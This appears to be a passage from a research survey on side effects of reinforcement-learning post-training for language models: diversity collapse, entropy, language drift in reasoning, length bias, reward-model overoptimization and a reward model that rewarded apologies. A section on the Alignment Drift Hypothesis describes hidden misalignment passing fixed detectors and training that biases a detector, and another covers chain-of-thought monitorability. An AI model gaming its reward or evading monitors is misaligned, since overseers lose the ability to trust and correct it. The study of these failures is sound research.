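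Language-model training differs from this setting. GRPO's reward gradient is zero when every answer is correct, and different prompts share parameters. Adam's rescaling resembles dividing by the gradient's length, but Adam rescales each weight separately. The theory makes lock-in plausible for such optimizers but doesn't prove it.

### What continued training does to hard problems

Pass@k can show whether the lost answers mattered. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, average accuracy (Pass@1) hardly changes, but Pass@256 for that problem drops from 92% to 23%.

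In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, the success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

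On two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, average Pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, the last three quarters of training. Over the same period, Pass@256, which measures coverage, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues call an update overtraining when it comes from a problem that can no longer improve the chosen measure. This happens early for Pass@256, because a problem with a true success rate of one in eight already has a Pass@256 within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Raising its success rate further improves Pass@1 but has almost no effect on Pass@256, and the same update may take probability away from rare solutions to other problems.

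To test this, they trained a separate model on each group of problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes out of eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the losses grew with the number of successes.

The intervention supports the paper's explanation, but it is less clear that the model learned to solve new kinds of problem. GRPO's advantages are zero when all eight rollouts fail, so the experiment used a version that penalizes every failure. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and spreads their probability over all other answers, so Pass@256 could rise simply because the model's attempts become more varied. The problems on which all eight rollouts fail also include some the model could already solve occasionally, since a problem with a Pass@256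 of 99% still fails all eight rollouts 87% of the time.

Before ordinary training, the model failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 held-out problems. By epoch 2, it had solved 70 of them at least once, but only 27 more than once and three at least five times. A single new success is weak evidence that the model improved, because if an unchanged model solved a problem once across the two evaluations, that success would be equally likely to occur in either one.

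The evidence for losses is stronger. By epoch 20, the model failed every attempt on 152 of the 711 problems it could originally solve, and it solved only 38 that it originally could not. These two numbers should have been about equal if success rates had not changed. The model had originally solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times each. The sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, so looser settings might recover some of the losses.

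The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much an increase in its success rate p is expected to raise Pass@k. The slope of Pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, the method averages this slope over the posterior for p after m successes in n rollouts, using a uniform prior. With eight rollouts and k = 16, the weights are 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero, one, two and three successes. The method drops problems with four or more successes from the update.

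The table compares the gating method with weighted REINFORCE, a simpler method that also multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.3.

| Training | OlympiadBench, Pass@1 / Pass@256 | MinervaMath, Pass@1 / Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| The same run at epoch 5 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| Without problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
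| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Gating preserves the untrained model's coverage on these benchmarks but does not extend it, and it slightly lowers Pass@1. Skipping well-solved problems has much of the same effect. On AIME 2025, gating raised Pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Each method had one training run, and the paper's two figures for weighted REINFORCE on OlympiadBench differ by 0.9 points, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

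### How the loss spreads to unsolved problems

Narrowing on solved problems would do little harm if it did not spread to other problems. To test whether it spreads, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared a whole training run with repeated sampling from the original model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B. They counted how many training questions each procedure had solved at least once. If training uses 16 rollouts per question in each epoch, ten epochs correspond to 160 samples per question from the original model.

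Training solved more questions at first, but eventually solved fewer than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. This should be impossible if training on one question did not affect answers to the others, because a question with no correct rollouts gives no reward gradient and the policy's answers to it should stay as varied as before. But the trained models tried fewer distinct final answers on questions they had not yet solved, so the loss of variety must have spread through the shared parameters. The comparison of distinct answers is not exact, because training and sampling from the untrained model leave somewhat different questions unsolved. Jin and colleagues also saw entropy fall on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on mathematics.

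Song and colleagues tried rewarding rare answers with a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the policy has given that final answer to that question. Counting answers is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, far fewer than the possible reasoning texts. The bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the policy back too often to answers already found to be wrong.

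A revised version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus for an answer is positive until the policy has given that answer four times, and negative after that. Groups in which every answer is correct get no bonus, because a negative bonus would make correct answers less likely. Averaged over three seeds, this version beat GRPO on nearly all test measures.

### Two ways for training to end

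The policy can end up so narrow that its rollouts are nearly identical. Hao and colleagues note that advantages then distinguish less between answers, and training stagnates. If one answer has a probability of 99.9%, all eight rollouts in a group give it 99.2% of the time, and when they do, the reward gradient from that group is zero. This is harmless if the answer is correct, but if it is wrong, a correct alternative with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in a hundred, so the policy has almost no chance to learn it.

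A run by Yu and colleagues shows how hard recovery can be, although identical correct answers did not cause the collapse. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero.

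The other ending starts when training makes correct answers less likely, even though each one has a positive advantage. This can happen because answers share parameters. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of answer i is proportional to

Σⱼ Aⱼ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

where gᵢ is the gradient of that answer's log-probability and the brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. Suppose a group has two correct answers with advantages of +1 and two wrong ones with −1. The correct answers' gradients have length 1, the wrong ones' have length 3, and the cosine between any two is 0.9. For a correct answer, the two correct gradients contribute 1 + 0.9 and the two wrong ones −2.7 each, for a total of −3.5. Its probability falls. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves the general case: if the gradients are similar enough and the wrong answers'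 gradients are sufficiently longer, every sampled answer becomes less likely.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes lazy likelihood displacement, in which the likelihood of correct answers stagnates or falls during training. Deng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with GRPO to answer questions using a search engine. The likelihood of correct answers stayed flat at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120, while rewards rose in both phases. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and training collapsed.

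The decline reinforces itself because an answer's gradients grow as it becomes less likely, so wrong answers change the shared parameters more. The gradient for a sampled token's logit is 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so it is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.9 for one at 10%. Search makes the problem worse because wrong answers often begin with a good query. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers had a correct first search, which GRPO penalized along with the rest of the answer. When Deng and colleagues applied single updates to individual questions, correct answers became less likely in more than half the cases during the last phase.

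Entropy rose before this collapse, so a trainer watching only for low entropy would have missed it. Rising rewards would not have been a warning sign either. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an answer's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible. The penalty stabilized training and improved average results by 37% to 45% relative to plain GRPO. The evidence comes from search tasks with long interactions, and the collapse may be less common in ordinary mathematics training.

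### What total entropy leaves out

Entropy depends on the probabilities of both correct and wrong answers, so the size of a drop in entropy doesn't show whether a policy has lost correct solutions. A policy that gives two correct solutions 25% each and five wrong answers 10% each has an entropy of 1.84 nats. If training raises each correct solution to 47.5% and lowers each wrong answer to 1%, entropy falls to 0.94 nats, but the policy keeps both correct solutions. If training instead shifts all the probability of one correct solution to the other, entropy falls only to 1.50 nats, but the policy loses one of its two correct solutions.

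Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters and found that entropy did not predict how the methods ranked in accuracy. GTPO, a GRPO variant, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet it scored 61.0% on MATH-500 with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger one, compared with 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. In all twelve comparisons, wrong answers had higher entropy than correct answers to the same questions, though two of the differences could have been due to chance.

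GTPO's narrowness showed when the model had 64 attempts at each problem. At three billion parameters, it solved 85.6% of MATH-500 problems at least once (Pass@64), compared with 92.8% for the untrained model. It also kept 83.7% of the original variety of correct solution methods, the smallest share among the trained models measured. All of those models lost some variety, though one lost only 0.1%. Methods that kept more variety tended to have higher Pass@64, but this pattern rests on five or six models at each size, with one run of each. Entropy may therefore be a poor guide to a model's best single answer but still be somewhat useful for detecting a loss of range.

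Controls on entropy have a similarly mixed record. Clip-Higher raises only the upper clipping limit, for instance from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens in correct answers gain more probability. Clip-Cov drops the updates of a few tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and KL-Cov instead applies a KL penalty to such tokens. Jin and colleagues compared these methods with several alternatives on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and all runs except the second took four optimizer steps per batch.

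| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Randomly dropped positive updates | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Adjusted weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

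The entropy controls raised Pass@64 by about 2 to 5 points but barely changed average accuracy. Taking one step per batch, without these controls, did about as well on Pass@64 as most of them. Randomly dropping some positive updates, regardless of covariance, also recovered part of the loss. Clip-Higher stopped entropy from collapsing but did not control it afterward, and in these runs it rose.

Larger models may benefit more from KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to Cui and colleagues' method in a training library, reports that Qwen2.5-32B averaged 52.2% with KL-Cov and 45.8% with GRPO, while the seven-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points. These results come from the method's developers. Jin and colleagues tested a different seven-billion-parameter model and found that average accuracy was slightly lower with KL-Cov than with GRPO.

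Keeping entropy high does not always help. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, but hurt them on MATH-500, whose problems have fewer. Penalizing entropy had the opposite effects. They therefore change the reward only for correct answers, subtracting a term that grows with the answer's probability, so that rare correct solutions receive a higher reward than common ones. Their practical version also penalizes variety among wrong answers, and they report gains in Pass@1 and Pass@k on puzzles and mathematics.

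## Drift in wording, length and other traits the reward does not grade

A policy can keep solving the same problems correctly while changing how it writes the solutions. In RLVR the checker usually grades only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can become longer, stranger or partly Chinese without lowering the reward.

### Why the reasoning is free to change

Let z be the written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, and y* the correct answer to prompt x. The expected reward is

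Σ π(z | x) π(y* | x, z), summed over every possible z

Reasoning affects the expected reward only by changing the probability of reaching the correct answer, y*. Suppose a policy solves 17 × 24 either in full sentences or by writing "340, 68, 408", and each style reaches 408 with probability 0.99. The expected reward is then 0.99 however often the policy uses each style.

The updates still change the mix, just as they make some equally good solutions more common than others. If most of the successful answers in a group happen to be jottings, jotting becomes more common, and so do any odd phrases in those answers. A policy also has far more habits of wording than methods of multiplying.

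Supervised fine-tuning does penalize such changes, because its loss covers every token of the example's reasoning. If a model's probability of writing that reasoning falls from 50% to 5%, its loss on the example rises by ln 10, or about 2.3.

### What the theorems establish

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turn this contrast into theorems. They define language drift as the average over prompts of

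KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. An RLVR run is any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, and a supervised run is any sequence whose loss on the training data never rises. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Vocabulary and text length are finite, and people, training data and models all give every possible text some probability, however tiny.

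Under these assumptions, drift has a finite upper limit in supervised training but not in RLVR. To prove that drift in RLVR has no limit, Sullivan and Koller imagine a policy that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. They mix it with the starting policy in the ratio n to 1. The mixture's reward is never below the starting reward, but as n grows, the probability of all normal reasoning approaches zero and the KL divergence approaches infinity.

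This proves that such a sequence exists, but not that training would produce it. The definition of a run includes no optimizer, learning rate or KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller accept that RLVR only makes drift possible, and they cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends toward solutions close to the original model.

The finite limit for supervised training also allows severe drift. A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time and imitates the training data perfectly the other 1% has a loss on a whole solution at most ln 100, or 4.6, above the minimum. If the starting model's loss was higher than that, moving to the gibberish model would count as an improvement in a supervised run. Supervised training would not stay there, because moving probability back to the example solutions lowers the loss further. A reward on the final answer provides no such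 correction, and this difference seems more useful than the one between a finite and an infinite limit.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers cannot limit language drift without also limiting performance.

But the drift in this theorem need not involve the reasoning. The best possible policy always gives the best answer, while people sometimes give other answers, and that alone makes the divergence infinite. Suppose people reach the correct answer, 408, 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a policy copies their reasoning exactly but makes fewer errors. Its drift is 0 at 90% accuracy, 0.14 at 99% and 0.37 at 99.9%. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23.

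Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if people usually get a problem wrong, a policy that attaches right answers to people's wrong reasoning has changed what the reasoning means. This is a fair point about very hard problems, but it does not show that legible reasoning reduces accuracy in general, and they have not yet tested the trade-off in an experiment.

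### Drift in three small models

One study tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces more drift than supervised training by training three base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The RLVR runs used DAPO, and both methods used five random seeds.

Nobody can compute the distribution of human language, so researchers measured legibility instead. They cut each solution off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-tuned models predict the final answer from each fragment without the original question. They scored each prediction by whether it matched the policy's own answer, even when that answer was wrong.

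The last three rows of the table give the area between the legibility curves for RLVR and supervised training. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
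| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gap for readers from other seeds, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Qwen's low starting score understates its ability to solve the problems. The untrained models kept inventing and answering new questions after the one they had been given, and the grader took the last answer. Qwen's first answer was right in another 41% of cases, so learning to stop there would have been enough to raise its accuracy to about 61%. Llama and Gemma could have gained only 6 and 2 percentage points this way and had to learn to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

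Three models are weak evidence for that conclusion, since Qwen differs from the others in other ways besides how much it had to learn. The supervised runs also trained on clear, human-written solutions. Without a legibility score for the untrained models, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from RLVR making the reasoning less legible and how much from supervised training making it more legible.

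The sample solutions are odd but mostly readable. After RLVR, one Llama model was asked the price of a $100 dog grooming with a 30% discount. It called the $100 the cost of the dog, then correctly answered $70. In another problem it subtracted 2 from 25 by writing 2 − 25 = 23. When Sullivan and Koller swapped in reasoning from a different question, the probability of the original answer dropped, which shows that the models did depend on this text.

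Sullivan and Koller tested whether the runs had drifted in the same direction by replacing the outside readers with models trained by the same method from other seeds. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models understood each other less well than their supervised counterparts did, which they take as evidence that each run developed its own way of writing. The RLVR reasoning may instead have been harder for any reader to understand. The gap between the RLVR and supervised models was smaller with these related readers than with the outside ones, so some of the drift may have been shared across runs.

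When these runs ended, Llama was still failing about three quarters of the problems and Gemma nearly nine in ten. The reward still separated good answers from bad, so language can drift before the signal is exhausted. These runs cannot show whether drift continues once a policy solves every problem, but when a model was trained on a single example, its text became garbled long after it had solved that example.

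### Illegible reasoning in larger models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of drift in a large model. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the reward graded only the accuracy and format of its answers. The model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller, citing DeepSeek's report, say that adding a reward term to discourage language mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. They see this as consistent with their trade-off theorem, but note that bilingual people also switch languages, so the mixing may not be drift in their sense.

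OpenAI's o3 has produced strange text in its reasoning, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which is quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *The unintelligibility is ours*. One suggestion there is that o3's style gradually changed because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. Repeating a word is inefficient, which counts against the idea that the policy had invented a better language for reasoning. But we can't tell from a few striking fragments how common such text is, or which stage of training caused it.

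The most systematic survey has turned out to be partly unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense before returning to a coherent final answer. Cutting off the reasoning where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the nonsense was useful.

The blogger nostalgebraist then reran the R1 test with a different company hosting the model, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. R1 answered each of 100 hard science questions three times, and GPT-4o graded legibility.

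| DeepSeek-R1 | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |

In the rerun, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. The original host had probably been running a damaged copy of the model, which means much of the gibberish came from a deployment fault rather than reinforcement learning. Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. He still thinks the models benefited somewhat from the illegible text, because reasoning can help a model even if clearer reasoning would help it more.

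Developers care about legibility partly because they read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes this harder is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning became easier to monitor during the first 300 steps of RLVR. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the largest scales of the time. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows, and that better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

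Some of the lost transparency may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in three models that had been deliberately trained to reason less transparently. The reward does not use a monitor, so it does not teach the policy to fool one.

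### Why wrong answers grow longer

R1-Zero's answers also became longer as its scores rose, which many researchers took as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found another explanation in the loss function in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO. GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens before averaging over answers, so each token's weight is the answer's advantage divided by the answer's length.

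Suppose two wrong answers to 17 × 24 both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 400. Dividing each advantage by the answer's length gives a weight of −0.01 per token for the short answer and −0.0025 for the long one. Training pushes down each token of the short answer four times as hard, so the policy's wrong answers tend to grow longer. If both answers were correct, with an advantage of +1, the weights would be +0.01 and +0.0025, which favours the short one. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every answer, so tokens in answers with the same advantage get equal weights.

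Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. In both runs, answers at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. Dr. GRPO removes both the averaging over answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length averaging.

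Later studies agree more on the direction of the bias than on its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes the growth disproportionately to wrong answers. In its experiments, a supervised method with a similar weighting produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right ones alone. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers grew from 281 tokens early in a GRPO run to 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. That test used only 100 grade-school problems, so the difference could easily be chance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in a GRPO-trained Qwen3-1.7B, but differences in problem difficulty would also produce that pattern, because harder problems need longer solutions and cause more mistakes.

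*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias matters little in GRPO, because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly offset each other, and that the bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. It also predicts that answers lengthen when accuracy is low and shorten when accuracy is high. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) removed the bias and repeated its comparison of training on right and wrong answers, and the performance trends stayed the same.

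The bias should therefore be strongest in a policy that has stopped improving while still making many mistakes. It disappears in groups where every answer is right, unless the reward includes a separate length penalty.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* extends the idea of drift to a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The paper's Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that if developers' tests for alignment are fixed and unreliable, an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if the developers select for alignment at each step.

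The argument is an analogy with thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of heat, and random motion destroys it unless a burner keeps supplying energy. Alignment may likewise be an unusual arrangement of a model's weights. Developers can keep restoring it by removing misaligned versions, but the versions their tests miss survive and accumulate.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model that passes every test is also unusual, so random changes need not produce one. Their hypothesis holds only if such hidden misalignment is possible in far more ways than alignment, if training can move from one to the other without scores getting worse, and if long training favours whichever is possible in more ways. They know of no experiments that have tested these claims.

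They study this in a toy model whose only parameters are capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and a good detector reading, and occasionally lowers alignment slightly. Whenever the detector flags a problem, the update improves alignment a little but also biases the detector toward finding none. Eventually the reading stays perfect while alignment falls. When they added a penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. The result depends on whether fooling a detector makes a real model worse at its other tasks, which nobody has established.

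In a simulated population of 10,000 agents, alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drifted quickly were soon caught and replaced, which left those that drifted slowly.

Their experiment on real models was small. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instruction-following examples that neither favoured nor discouraged alignment. They then gave it scenarios in which it could obey the law or protect its own power, and its choices barely changed. GPT-4o-mini chose the misaligned options more often at first and then less often again, and they could not explain the difference between the models. This was supervised training with no detector, so it tested only whether alignment erodes when nobody selects for it, not whether selection with a fixed metric eventually fails.

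Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current systems. One of their reasons is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning appears mostly benign, even though the model had no training for honesty or harmlessness.

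## When the learned reward rises and quality falls

A learned reward model scores the whole response, so RLHF could in principle discourage padding, garbled text and other drift in wording that a program checking only the final answer would miss. But the reward model learned what people like from a limited sample of responses, usually written by the policy before reinforcement learning. As training moves the policy away from those responses, differences in reward increasingly come from the reward model's mistakes.

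### Why the reward model becomes less accurate

Under the usual formula for training a reward model on pairs of answers, if one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it 73% of the time. This training does little to make the scores accurate for answers unlike any in the training pairs.

Suppose an explanation's true quality is L − L²/6, where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 300 words and returns to zero at 600. The reward model is trained only on explanations with lengths spread evenly from 50 to 150 words, and it can fit only a straight line. The best-fitting line is 0.15 + 0.67L.

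| Length in words | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 150 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 4.15 |

The reward model is almost perfect on the answers it was trained on. More comparisons between short answers would not improve it, because the line is already the best fit for them. But if the policy now writes explanations of 500 and 520 words, the longer ones get the higher reward and the positive advantage, although they are worse.

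*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same argument in general form. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is usually not the best available model for a later policy's answers, even when it is trained on unlimited comparisons. This assumes that the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption. In the paper's two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current samples dropped quickly, and the true reward rose at first, then fell.

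### The experiment with a "gold" reward model

Measuring this decline in a real run would require fresh human judgments at many points, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

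They also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. Two formulas fitted the gold score's gain R:

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast that gain erodes. The slope of the second curve is a − b − b log d, so quality peaks when log d = a/b − 1. The gain falls back to zero when log d = a/b. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = e² and the zero is at d = e³.

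| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 121 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.44 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 625 | −0.55 |

The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the constants. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700. Under the formula, stopping at half the peak distance loses less of the gain than stopping at twice that distance, since the first gives 85% of the maximum and the second 61%.

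Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and nearly the same a. A small decrease in b can have a large effect because the distance at which the gain peaks depends exponentially on a/b. In the example, lowering b from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from 7.4 to 15.6 and raises the best gain from 0.74 to 1.25.

More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not raise it. A larger policy, with six billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

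The 55 nats in the example are not a general danger threshold. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. A policy can also change without affecting either score. If it starts mixing languages and neither reward model rewards or penalizes that, d rises while quality stays the same.

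The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several others, and it cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment cannot measure cases where people themselves prefer an answer that merely looks good.

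### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary random error in the reward would not produce the second half of the curve. If the reward is quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of reward brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. With noise variance a quarter of the quality variance, that is 0.8 points. The policy improves less than its reward suggests, but it keeps improving. (Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can behave differently.)

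Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They interpret the coefficient a in their fitted curve as reflecting random error and b as reflecting failures on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why larger reward models mostly reduced b. The experiment did not vary the two kinds of error separately, so this remains an interpretation.

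The curve also appears under other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length, a known bias, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

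Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the scaling law. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of answers by reward, so the result is weaker evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

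### Apologies and self-written rubrics

A reward model can go wrong simply by overvaluing one phrase. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began apologizing persistently, and the run collapsed. They present the case as an illustration and don't report how often the policy apologized or how soon it started.

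The bonus for apologizing could have been small, because GRPO's normalization would magnify it. Once nearly every answer contains an apology, the bonus no longer creates reward differences within a group, but by then the policy has already learned to apologize.

Rubrics are meant to prevent such shortcuts by dividing quality into many requirements. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a model research each question and list what a good answer should or should not contain. A judge model marked each requirement as met or not, and the reward was the share met. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 1,000 questions per round, with four rollouts per question and a small KL penalty.

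In one version, the policy wrote its own rubrics. After the first round it scored 57.0 on GPQA and 84.0 on MMLU, and it did better on expert reasoning than a version trained with GPT-5's rubrics. But it did worse on agentic tasks, which require several steps of research with tools. The versions differed only in the source of the rubrics, so the rubrics probably caused the difference.

Two more rounds, each with new rubrics from the latest policy, largely repaired the imbalance. By the third round, the MMLU score had reached 85.3. This is encouraging because the repair needed no outside model to write the rubrics, and because the damage did not simply accumulate with training. A reward that the policy helps to write could still omit whatever the policy fails to detect, and more rounds would not necessarily expose the omission.

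### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

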